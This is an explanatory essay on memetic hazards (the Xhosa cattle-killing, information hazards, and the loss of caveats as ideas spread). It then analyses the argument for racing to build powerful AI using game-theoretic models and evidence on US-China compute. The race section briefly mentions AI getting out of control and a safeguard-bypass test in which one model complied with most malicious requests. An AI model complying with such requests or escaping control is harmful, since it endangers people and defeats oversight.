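# Memetic hazards: how compelling ideas can lead careful researchers to do harm

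## What is a memetic hazard, and why do such ideas spread?

A memetic hazard is an idea that spreads because it is compelling, whether or not it is true, and that leads people who accept it to do harm. The word "memetic" comes from "meme", the biologist Richard Dawkins's name for an idea or practice that people copy from one another, changing it as they do. Intelligent people can do such harm, often with good intentions, when the idea persuades them that the harmful act is the responsible one.

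The Xhosa cattle-killing in southern Africa is a clear historical case. In 1856 a young Xhosa woman named Nongqawuse had a vision that if her people slaughtered their herds and got rid of their grain, the dead would return with finer animals and expel the British colonisers. A cattle disease was already spreading through the herds, which made the prophecy easier to believe. According to Kulveit's *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, the Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle. A year later about 40,000 people had starved to death, and the survivors had to ask the colonisers for help.

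Under this definition, the idea must spread because people find it appealing, and the harm must come through people who believe it. Nongqawuse's prophecy meets both conditions, since it offered a desperate people everything they wanted at once, and the believers killed the herds themselves. A stolen recipe for a poison doesn't meet the second condition, because a poisoner only needs to follow it. A doctrine that an army imposes doesn't meet the first, because it spreads by force.

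An idea spreads "whether or not it is true" if it would have spread about as well had it been false. Many ideas are compelling because the evidence for them is good, and that alone doesn't make them hazards. When an idea would have spread anyway, its popularity is no sign that anyone checked it, but it may still be true, and some of the people who hold it may have excellent reasons. This makes it hard to judge the main candidate for a memetic hazard in AI, the argument that a careful developer must build powerful systems quickly because a worse one will otherwise build them first.

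### Memes and selection

Dawkins introduced the meme in a small part of *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He wanted an example of a replicator other than DNA that Darwinian selection could act on. Selection needs variants, a way of copying them, and differences in how often each one is copied. Kulveit illustrates this with Black Forest cake. Bakers make many versions. Some taste better, some use ingredients that are easy to find locally, and some look good in photographs, which has mattered more since Instagram. Bakers copy those versions more often, and after enough copying the typical cake has changed, although no baker planned the change.

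Writers on memes borrow the term "fitness" from biology, where it means a variant's success at getting copied. Fog (2023), in *Whatever happened to memetics?*, defines a meme's fitness as its ability to spread, whether it helps or harms its carriers. One of his examples is a Facebook post claiming that a March with five Fridays, five Saturdays and five Sundays comes once in 823 years. March always has 31 days, so this happens whenever the month begins on a Friday, and Fog found it again in 2019 and 2024. People shared the post more than a million times in a single week. It promised money within four days to anyone who forwarded it and threatened a penalty for anyone who didn't, and sharing it took almost no effort.

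Selection puts some limit on how much an idea can hurt the people who carry it. Kulveit borrows this reasoning from epidemiology, where a pathogen that kills its hosts too quickly spreads badly. Similarly, a belief that visibly ruins its believers within a year will not recruit many more. Kulveit goes further with the cattle-killing prophecy, which nobody believes today, and says the belief died with the community it destroyed. "Destroyed" is too strong, since the Xhosa now number more than nine million, as a reader of the essay pointed out. The limit has little force when the harm comes late or falls on someone else, and Kulveit notes that the worst ideologies to have lasted mostly harm outsiders.

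Kulveit worries that the limit could disappear once ideas circulate mainly among AI systems, which do not starve when people do. He cites a small precedent from May 2024, when Google's AI, drawing on an eleven-year-old Reddit joke, recommended glue to keep cheese on a pizza. A journalist tried the recipe and wrote about it, and AI systems were soon citing that article. Other readers replied that this kind of selection would be indifferent to human welfare, which is a weaker claim than saying it would be hostile.

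### Information hazards, memetic downside risks and a quarrel over the name

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already defined a related concept, the information hazard, in *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011). It is a risk that arises when someone spreads, or might spread, true information that can cause harm or help someone to cause it. He deliberately excluded false information, remarking that many of the ways it does harm are obvious. One type is the data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Another is the idea hazard, in which a general idea is enough to create the risk. For example, a capable developer who learns that fission can power a bomb may be able to work out the details. A third is the attention hazard. If defenders talk constantly about viral weapons, an adversary may conclude that viruses are a promising area to explore, even though every fact in the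 discussion was already public.

None of these requires persuading anyone of anything contentious. Bostrom does list an "ideological hazard", in which an idea combines with others already in circulation to produce a harmful result that nobody intended. This is close to a memetic hazard, but the information still has to be true.

Aird (2020), in *Memetic downside risks*, a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, defines a memetic downside risk as a risk of unintended harm from the way an idea evolves as people repeat it, alter it and favour some versions over others. "Idea" here includes false claims, moral claims, plans and methods. Aird's example is "earning to give", the advice to take a well-paid job in order to donate more. The careers charity 80,000 Hours popularised it but held that only a minority of people should follow it. Journalists preferred the striking version and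 readers remembered the short one, so 80,000 Hours came to be known mainly for telling everyone to earn to give. 80,000 Hours says this put off people who would otherwise have been interested in its work.

Neither Bostrom's category nor Aird's contains the other. Convergence Analysis gives alternative medicine as a possible memetic downside risk that isn't an information hazard, because the harmful claims are false. A pathogen's genetic sequence in the hands of one person who intends to use it is an information hazard with no memetic side, since nobody has to pass it on or distort it. "Earning to give" differs from a memetic hazard as defined above, because the people who believed the simplified advice did nothing terrible, and the damage came from the people it put off. The Xhosa prophecy fits that definition but may not be a memetic downside risk, since nothing in Kulveit's account suggests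 that it had to change before it could do damage.

Writers disagree about what "memetic hazard" means. Some use it for knowledge that harms the person who has it, a sense that probably began with the SCP stories, a collaborative horror-fiction project in which merely learning of certain things is dangerous. Defenders of this usage argue that people already recognise the phrase, and that giving it a new meaning would cause confusion that outlasts any gain in logic. They also doubt that anyone needs a word for harmful ideas in general, since most people already agree that falsehoods are bad. Opponents reply that "meme" suggests copying and change, which have nothing to do with harm to the person who knows something, and that true information is only one kind of meme. Some of them propose "cognitohazard" or "direct information hazard" for knowledge that harms the person who has it. A few people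 instead use "memetic hazard" for a harmful idea that also motivates its holders to spread it.

| Term | What spreads | How the harm comes about | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memetic hazard | Any compelling idea, true or false | Believers act on it | The cattle-killing prophecy |
| Information hazard (Bostrom) | True information | Someone uses it, or merely learns it | A pathogen's genetic sequence |
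| Memetic downside risk (Convergence Analysis) | Any idea, including plans and values | The idea changes as people pass it on | "Earning to give" |
| "Memetic hazard" in the SCP sense | Knowledge, in fiction often impossible knowledge | Knowing it hurts the knower | A sight that drives the viewer mad |

### How an idea loses its caveats

In a post, Convergence Analysis suggests that ideas tend to move toward simplicity, salience, usefulness and perceived usefulness. It acknowledges that much of this is speculative and asks for better evidence.

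Simplicity is the most familiar reason. People find a short idea easier to remember, explain and understand, so the short version spreads more easily than the long one. The qualifications are usually dropped first, which the philosopher Stefan Schubert calls "hedge drift". A commenter under his post reported going back to Abraham Maslow's paper on the hierarchy of needs and being surprised to find that Maslow had presented the hierarchy as somewhat speculative and had described people who pursue the higher needs before meeting the lower ones. The commenter had previously criticised the theory for overlooking those points.

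A salient idea is one that stands out, often because it stirs a strong emotion. The post imagines an AI researcher who gives a talk on the reasons to think carefully about existential risk and some reasonable strategies for reducing it. Several newspapers cover the talk. The article that people share has a picture of the Terminator, a headline about extinction within 20 years and no strategies. Other newspapers then pick up that version, and serious work on the subject loses respect, even if nobody lies.

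People mostly benefit when more useful ideas replace less useful ones. Better research methods displace worse ones, for example, although faster research may also bring dangerous technologies sooner. Problems arise when an idea is useful to its holder for reasons unrelated to what it claims. A political belief can show loyalty to a group, which gives people a motive to keep it, or even adopt a more extreme version, whatever the evidence. An idea may also be useful because it eases its holder's inner conflict, as Kulveit has argued elsewhere.

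When an idea's real usefulness is hard to check, its spread depends more on how useful it seems. For example, a scientist might report that a treatment did well in an exploratory trial with an unrepresentative sample. "This cures cancer" seems much more useful to a reader than the careful statement, and it attracts money that better candidates could have used. Convergence Analysis expects perceived usefulness to matter less where people can easily find out whether the idea works. A cook can find out the same evening that a recipe is bad, but there may never be a clean test of a claim about which company will build a technology in ten years and what would have happened otherwise.

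Chance also plays a part. In the children's game of telephone a whispered message changes at random, and some versions of an idea survive only because the right person happened to repeat them. But a small, steady advantage is enough to produce a large change without much luck. Suppose that an idea circulates in a caveated and a blunt version, that the blunt version starts at 1% of tellings, and that people retell it 1.2 times as often per round as the caveated one. Write $p_0$ for the starting share, $r$ for the ratio of retelling and $n$ for the number of rounds. The blunt version's share is then

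$$p_n = \frac{p_0 r^n}{1 - p_0 + p_0 r^n}.$$

With $p_0 = 0.01$ and $r = 1.2$, the blunt version's share is about 6% after 10 rounds, 28% after 20, 49% after 25 and 94% after 40. Most people who hear the idea at round 20 still hear the caveats, but by round 40 almost nobody does. The formula doesn't depend on whether the idea is true. Even if everyone accurately repeats what they heard, the caveats disappear because people who heard the blunt version talk about it a little more.

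The formula also gives a rough idea of how much correction would help. If one in ten retellings of the blunt version restores the caveats, the blunt version's share levels off at 40%. If one in six does, it loses its advantage and never spreads. These figures come from arithmetic, not from data on any real idea, and nobody knows whether 1.2 is a realistic ratio for an argument among researchers.

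### What people pass on: stories and news

The direct evidence that appeal drives retelling comes from psychologists who study urban legends. Heath, Bell and Sternberg (2001), in *Emotional Selection in Memes*, tested whether people pass stories on for their information, meaning their truth or moral, or for the emotion they arouse. They studied disgust because researchers had already described its triggers precisely. In one study, which controlled for truth and other informational factors, people were more willing to pass along the stories that disgusted them more. In another, Heath and colleagues drew legends at random and wrote versions of each that differed in how disgusting they were. People preferred to pass along the most disgusting version. Because the experimenters had altered the disgust themselves, the preference is hard to attribute to some other feature of the stories, although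 a stated preference in a study is weaker evidence than actual retelling.

Later experiments found a similar effect by passing stories down a chain of people, each of whom heard only the previous person's version. The disgusting stories kept more of their content. Stubbersfield tested other emotions too, by having 120 people, aged 16 to 52, read and recall legends in chains of three. They recalled highly emotional legends more accurately than less emotional ones, whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant. So the effect applies to amusement, interest and surprise as well as disgust, and to remembering a story as well as choosing to repeat it. But urban legends are very different from strategic arguments, such as a case for building faster, and no experiment of this kind has used arguments that professionals find compelling.

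*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) traced stories on Twitter from 2006 to 2017 that six fact-checking organisations had judged true, false or mixed. The data covered about 126,000 cascades (unbroken chains of retweets from a single original tweet) involving about 3 million people. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. After controlling for the original account's age, activity and following, the study found that people were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one. Automated accounts spread both kinds about equally, so they did not explain the gap.

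Vosoughi and colleagues proposed novelty as an explanation for why false rumours spread faster on Twitter. They compared the rumours that about 5,000 users had retweeted with tweets those users had seen in the previous 60 days. False rumours differed more from what the users had been reading than true ones did, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. The researchers wrote that they could not claim novelty causes retweets. Five years later, Fog cited the study in an essay, writing that false memes spread faster and wider because they are more surprising or emotionally touching, but left out the caveat about causation.

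Later research narrowed the finding. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, reanalysed the same Twitter data but compared false cascades only with true cascades of the same size, because large cascades tend to be deep and broad whatever they contain. Almost all the reported differences in structure disappeared. False news still produced larger cascades, but it looked like more infectious true news, with no sign that it spread by a different mechanism. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) looked at individual retweets instead of whole cascades. After controlling for cascade size, it found that false rumours still drew more retweets, but that this advantage shrank as a rumour aged.

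A more awkward problem is that the result may depend on who chooses the stories. Professional fact-checkers pick rumours that seem important or worrying, and a true rumour has to be rather odd to attract them. To test whether this had skewed their results, Vosoughi and colleagues had three students check a further 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had examined, and the results were nearly identical. But Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2022), in *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter*, found the opposite when ordinary users chose what to check. They studied 15,256 tweets that volunteers had assessed in the pilot of Birdwatch, Twitter's community fact-checking programme, when almost no other users could see the assessments. Misleading tweets received about 37% fewer retweets than the others, after controls for the author's following and the tone of the tweet.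 *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found a difference in the same direction after the programme had expanded.

In the Birdwatch comparison, volunteers had marked only 872 of the 15,256 tweets as not misleading, and people seldom write a note to defend an obscure tweet. Volunteers also tended to check accounts with many followers, whereas professionals tended to check rumours from smaller ones. Drolsbach and Pröllochs think this explains part of the conflict with the earlier work, but the rest remains unexplained.

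Evidence from other places is mixed too. On the Chinese platform Weibo, *Anger makes fake news viral online* (2020) found that fake news passed through longer chains of people than true news. *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023), which used Chilean Twitter data, found that true and false cascades had similar average sizes (485 and 457), but the false ones grew faster. During the 2017 French presidential election, people shared each fake story about 27 times on average and each debunking about 7 times. Yet *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks* counted only 4,888 shares of fake-news links among 60 million tweets, or about one in 12,000, though its list of fake stories may have missed many.

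The experiments on emotion therefore support the idea of a memetic hazard better than the famous result about lies on Twitter does, because in them researchers vary the appeal of a story and observe what people do with it. Whether falsehood has an advantage depends on the platform and on how researchers chose the sample. Memetic hazards can exist either way, as long as people pass ideas on for reasons other than truth.

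### What critics of memetics got right

Memetics, the attempt to build a science of memes, failed. It became popular in the 1990s, but scientists lost interest, and the *Journal of Memetics* stopped publishing in 2005. Fog, who is sympathetic to memetics, blames the analogy with genes. Geneticists dominated the early work and wrote elaborate mathematical models, but found no real data that fitted them. Researchers also argued at length about what one meme was. A gene is a stretch of DNA, but nobody could say whether a religion is one meme or ten thousand, or whether the meme is the thought in someone's head or the words on the page. Fog advises giving up on a precise unit and treating the meme as a fuzzy concept.

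Fuzziness would matter less if memetics had made good predictions. Blake Smith, a writer and podcaster on strange beliefs, argues in *A search for meming* that if anyone knew why some ideas spread so widely, advertising would work far better than it does. Calling a successful idea fit is empty if fitness only means success at spreading. Avoiding this circularity requires measuring an idea's appeal separately from its spread. Heath and colleagues did this by varying how disgusting a story was and then recording people's preference for passing it on. Much writing about memes, however, identifies an idea's appeal only after the idea has succeeded.

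According to a summary on the website Integral World, the anthropologist Dan Sperber objected that people rebuild ideas rather than copy them as a cell copies DNA. They take in a few cues and fill in the rest from what they already know and expect. If several people hear the same lecture and then explain it to others, their versions may drift in the same direction because their minds fill the gaps in the same way, even if no version outcompetes the others.

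In the toy model, this kind of loss can spread the blunt version even if people retell both versions equally often. Suppose that in each round 2% of those who hear the caveated version reconstruct it without the caveats. Starting again from 1%, the blunt version makes up about 56% of the tellings after 40 rounds. An observer who saw only the beginning and the end could not tell whether people had preferred the blunt version or had failed to reconstruct the caveated one. Both processes probably operate at once, and they call for different precautions, because making a caveat less dull may not make it easier to remember.

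Researchers have studied how culture changes without agreeing on a basic unit of culture. Turchin, who studies the evolution of societies, argues that they should continue without one, because nobody yet knows how the brain encodes cultural knowledge and the questions about society are too urgent to put off. Stubbersfield, Flynn and Tehrani (2017) review five features that may help a story survive retelling: information about survival, information about other people, emotion, a small violation of ordinary expectations, and agreement with stereotypes. Some researchers call these features "content biases", and others, following Sperber, call them "factors of attraction". They are narrower in scope than a general theory of memes, and experimenters can test them one at a time.

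Some critics say memetics is common sense, or that it is speculative and short of evidence. Convergence Analysis concedes in a footnote that they have a point, and that it applies to its own post. The concept of a memetic hazard can still be sound if they are right, because it requires that an idea comes in versions, that some versions appeal to people more or are easier to reconstruct, and that people act on what they come to believe. Culture doesn't need to have a smallest unit, and ideas don't need to be copied faithfully.

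Smith argues that adults build beliefs slowly into their existing model of the world rather than catching them like an infection, and that a new belief seldom settles quickly unless much of its support is already in place. He draws on the neuroscience writer Jeff Hawkins and admits that some of the reasoning is his own guesswork, but it fits the Xhosa case, in which Nongqawuse's prophecy came to people who were already losing their herds and wanted the British gone. On this view, a compelling argument is most dangerous to people who already hold most of its premises, and they will often be the people who know the subject best.

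Smith also objects to how people use the metaphor. Dawkins called religion a virus of the mind but exempted science, which also spreads by copying, because he thought science deserved to spread. Elon Musk speaks of a "woke mind virus". Both had already judged the idea, and calling it a virus added contempt but no reason to reject it. "Memetic hazard" can be used the same way. Since the definition leaves open whether the idea is true, someone who calls an argument a memetic hazard still has to show what is wrong with it.

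## What does the AI race argument claim, and when is it sound?

The race argument, that a careful developer must build powerful AI before a worse one does, needs five premises:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not we do.
2. Whoever builds it first will gain lasting influence over what follows.
3. We would be safer than the rival, or would use that influence better.
4. If we speed up, we become more likely to be first.
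5. Our speeding up adds little danger of its own.

In the company version, "we" are a laboratory that worries about the risks, the rival is one that doesn't, and the third premise is mostly about accidents. In the national version, "we" are the United States and its allies, the rival is China, and the third premise is mostly about what each government would do with the power. Someone can accept one version and reject the other. For example, a person who thinks American companies are all equally careless has no reason to help one beat another, but may still want them all to stay ahead of China.

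The argument works only if the rival will keep up its pace whatever we do. If the rival would slow down when we did, we could avoid the danger without beating anyone. The first premise is easy to accept if it only means that somebody will build the technology eventually, but that weaker claim isn't enough to support the argument.

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) distinguish between whether racing serves the racer's own interests and whether it is morally right. A government might gain by racing even if the world as a whole lost. Someone who builds AI faster for humanity's sake has to defend the stronger claim that the world is better off if their side wins.

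### The case for building faster

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the national version of the argument in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to bring a military advantage comparable perhaps only to nuclear weapons, which an authoritarian government could use to conquer other countries and control its own people completely. He also wrote, "Every month of lead will matter for safety too." He argued that two evenly matched sides would each neglect safety for fear of the other, while a side with a comfortable lead could use some of that lead for alignment research when the danger is greatest.

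Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, made the national case more recently in its essay *2028* (2026). It argues that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could remove that need. One of its examples is its own Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without help. Anthropic writes that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to it. Anthropic also expects close competition to push companies to test models less before release and to make governments reluctant to regulate. It thinks the United States and its allies may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act now.

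Anthropic also offers evidence that American laboratories are more careful. As of 2025, only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. When a US government centre tested models with a common technique for getting round their safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, and American models with 8%. This is good evidence about safeguards against misuse, but much weaker evidence about which country could keep control of a superintelligence, because neither has had to do so.

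Most of what Anthropic asks governments to do would slow the rival. It wants tighter controls on chip exports and action against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. Slowing the rival gives the leader more time, whereas building faster to get ahead leaves everyone with less. So a person can support export controls without accepting that anyone should speed up. But Anthropic also wants democracies to adopt AI faster, and it builds frontier models itself. It dislikes the word "race" because it expects a continuing contest with no finish line.

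### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the worry about cut corners into a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

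A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and at $e = 1$ it regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

Suppose first that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the second team has to drop to $s - \Delta$ to draw level. A victory at that level is worth $s - \Delta$ to it, while letting the leader win is worth $(1 - e)s$. The two are equal when

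$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e},$$

so this is as much safety as the leader can afford, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and total enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and disaster follows 80% of the time. If enmity is only 0.4, the same lead buys a safety level of 0.5.

Extra teams usually make this worse because they narrow the gap between the top two. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is total, going from two teams to five cuts the average lead from one third to one sixth and raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. If capabilities range from 0 to 4, so that skill counts for more than corner-cutting, the chance rises from 23% to 45%. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

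More information about the teams' capabilities also increases the danger, which the abstract of *Racing to the precipice* calls surprising. Suppose the same two teams, with capabilities between 0 and 1, know neither their own capability nor the other's. Each then settles on a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50% instead of 67%. Teams that know they are nearly level give up almost all safety, while a team that doesn't know where it stands might be giving up safety for nothing. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams increases the danger if capability matters little, but can reduce it if capability matters a lot.

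The model supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a larger lead makes the leader safer. But it weakens a careful company's case for joining the race, since a new entrant tends to narrow the lead. Every team in the model would take full precautions if doing so didn't risk losing the race, and the danger comes from how close its rivals are. A company that is careful today might therefore behave much like its rivals once it was level with them.

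### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or no race

Whether racing is the best move depends on how each side ranks the possible outcomes. The first row of the table uses Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's numbers for how advocates of racing see the situation. The other rows show what happens when the ranking changes. Only the order of the numbers matters, and the rival's payoffs mirror ours.

| Game | Both hold back | We race alone | Both race | We hold back alone | Our best move |
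| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Do what the rival does |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Do the opposite of the rival |
| No race | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. A promise to hold back does little to prevent this, because each side gains by breaking it. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, and each may settle for a hare if they doubt the other. If an AI race has this structure, an agreement to hold back can work as long as both sides trust it, so verification helps a great deal.

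Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower two values in the first row. They reduce the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner might not be able to dominate everyone else. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only in the sense that it is no longer strictly dominant. Racing alone now ties with mutual restraint, and racing is still better if the rival races, so a self-interested government with any doubt about its rival would race. For the game to be a stag hunt, racing alone has to be worth less than mutual restraint. That is plausible if a lone racer could also lose control of its AI or provoke an attack, but it needs a further argument.

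In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), including Dung, estimate the point at which one game turns into another. Two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure the researchers take from surveys of experts. They measure how bad a catastrophe would be, $C$, in multiples of the value of a safe victory. In their model, catastrophe can be much worse than losing to a hated rival, whereas Armstrong and colleagues treated it as no worse.

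For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give two thresholds for $C$, about 1.6 and 8.9. Each state does best to race if $C$ is below the lower threshold and to pause if it is above the higher one, whatever the other state does. Between the two thresholds, they are in a stag hunt. With twice as much uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is less certain to succeed. If one state is far ahead, a fourth outcome is possible, in which the leader pauses and the other races to catch up.

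Human extinction seems easily more than nine times as bad as victory is good, but governments act on the harm they perceive. Roussel and colleagues accept that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, although they think concern is growing. In their formulas, a state that "pauses" still develops AI, with perfect safety, and can still win, which makes pausing more attractive than stopping. The researchers add that self-interest is necessary for a moratorium but may not be enough, since states would still need a way to check on each other.

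Companies may be in a different game from states. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which a developer that ignores precautions works faster but loses its own gains if disaster strikes. If ignoring precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and the prize is close, safe development is better for the group whenever the risk of disaster is above 33%, but careless developers come to predominate until the risk reaches 78%. Below 33%, carelessness is better for everyone in the model, but only because the model assumes no harm to people outside the race. In simulations where some developers had many more connections than others, fewer developers were careless.

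### The break-even condition

A simple calculation shows how much extra danger a careful entrant can justify. Suppose that a rival is sure to win if we stay out, and that its AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. If we enter, we win 30% of the time, and our AI carries a 10% risk. The total risk is then

$$0.3 \times 10\% + 0.7 \times 20\% = 17\%,$$

so our entry seems to have made the world safer by 3 points. But suppose that our entry also hurries everyone and raises the risk by 4 points whoever wins. The total is now 21%, and we would have done better to stay out.

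Write $r$ for the rival's risk, $q$ for ours, $w$ for our chance of winning and $d$ for the risk that our entry adds. Entry reduces the total risk only if

$$d < w(r - q).$$

In the example this means less than 3 points. The limit shrinks quickly if we have overestimated our chance of winning or our own safety. If our chance of winning is 10% rather than 30%, the limit is 1 point. If it is 30% but competition forces us to cut corners until our own risk is 18%, the limit is 0.6 points. Experts disagree about the risk of catastrophe by far more than 3 points, so nobody can do this calculation with much precision.

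The formula counts only catastrophes, but people who hold the national version also care which side wins if there is no catastrophe. Suppose a safe victory by the rival is worth half as much as one by us, and a catastrophe is worth nothing. Entering the race is then worthwhile as long as it adds less than about 23 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If the rival's safe victory is worth 90% as much as ours, the limit is about 6 points. So the national version depends mainly on how bad it would be to lose, rather than on how much safer we are, which is the main factor in the company version. Someone who regards defeat as no better than extinction will accept almost any risk to compete.

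Both calculations compare entering the race with doing nothing. A careful actor may have other options, such as sharing safety research or pressing for an agreement. If one of these would reduce the rival's risk from 20% to 16%, it would be better than entering at a 17% risk, even if entry added no danger.

### Does the situation reward racing?

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, objects that people can race even when their situation doesn't reward it. She wrote in *Time* in 2023 that one side in a classic arms race could always get ahead and win, but with AI the winner may be the AI itself. She compared developers to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person thinks he should sprint, because the ice may break anyway and he can sprint more carefully than someone else would.

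Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, uses two analogies to try to make the distinction easier to remember. If chess champions play chess at a tournament where all the prizes are for checkers, they are playing chess, but they have misunderstood how to win. She then imagines several cities, each trying to haul a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies can do the same. The horses may hold treasure or enemy soldiers. A city can't work out whether to haul in its horse just from knowing that other cities are hauling in theirs.

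Grace thinks people use "it's a race" to justify both imposing large risks on others and giving up on coordination. Both uses require that racing is in the racers' interests, which the speed of other laboratories doesn't establish. In her Trojan horse analogy, she leaves open what is in the horses. The analogy also differs from AI in a way that helps the racers' case, because in the legend only the city that opens its gates falls. A misaligned AI could harm everyone wherever it was built, so a laboratory that refuses to build one is still exposed to the risk from others. This supports racing only if the racer's own entry would lower the total risk, so the break-even condition still applies.

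Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum challenge the fifth premise more directly. Defenders of speed often argue that alignment researchers need advanced systems to study, and may eventually need their help, so slowing AI progress also slows safety research. They reply that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation. Much safety research also consists of tests for when a system is too dangerous to release, which are useless if the race keeps the developer from stopping. And alignment wouldn't remove every danger, since people could deliberately misuse an obedient AI, or a country that feared defeat might attack.

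The second premise is also weaker than it looks. A very advanced AI might defeat today's systems but not those of a competitor a few months behind. Competitors can also keep up by stealing a model. Observers generally place AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five means they could resist a determined state. If AI rapidly improved AI, the leader could gain a larger lead but would also find it harder to stay in control.

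One objection to restraint is that the rival will race anyway, so most of the danger will exist whatever we do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny that this is certain, and argue that restraint makes the rival less likely to race. They take no position on what to do if it were certain. They also consider a policy of threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead, but think it might be unstable and could lead to war. They prefer agreements that each side can verify, and concede that without them a race may be hard to avoid if AGI really does offer a decisive advantage.

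In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a country that races may lose, that it may provoke a war, and that everyone may lose control of AI. They respond in particular to Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to use its lead to make time for safety and then negotiate from strength. They object that China might attack before the United States reached superintelligence, that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home, and that the current administration has shown little interest in using a lead to work on alignment. The last objection is the most damaging, because a lead makes anyone safer only if the leader is willing to give some of it up.

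The argument about war is less certain. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over data centres. They think war would become more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was improving itself rapidly.

### China's computing power and aims

The United States has far more computing power for AI than China. According to an analysis cited by Anthropic, Huawei will produce 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, puts the American advantage at about ten to one and thinks this gives the US a lead of one or two years. He expects China to compete seriously on computing power by about 2035, and probably to pull ahead after that.

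The American lead in models is smaller, which Anthropic blames on smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad and distillation. It estimates the lead at several months or more. Federal prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alexander cites projections that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without smuggling, ten times as much with it, and about twice as much if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips. Washington has since allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the American government isn't consistently racing either.

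China's aims are harder to establish. Alexander believes that its leaders want to "fast follow" by accepting a lag of a year or two in models while putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner than the Americans. Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and don't see the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed out that anyone could download many leading models, which would be strange in a real race. That evidence is now weaker, because Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves.

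Some Chinese companies are clearly trying to reach the frontier. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, believes in superintelligence, and the chief executive of Alibaba has announced a plan to reach it, with more than $53 billion of investment. But the evidence for a state project to reach superintelligence first is thin. The national version of the race argument depends on a rival that will keep going even if the United States slows down. The companies might do that, though with far fewer chips.

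It is also uncertain how quickly a better model would give a country more power. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who writes ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, criticises Anthropic's essay in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Anthropic expects armies to deploy new capabilities within weeks. Ding replies that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. This slower adoption also counts against Alexander's view that China is strongest in applications. A reader objected that Ding gave too little weight to AI that improves itself, which could make the history of electricity a poor guide. Ding also doubts that a large American lead would necessarily be safer, and notes that chip controls make cooperation with China harder.

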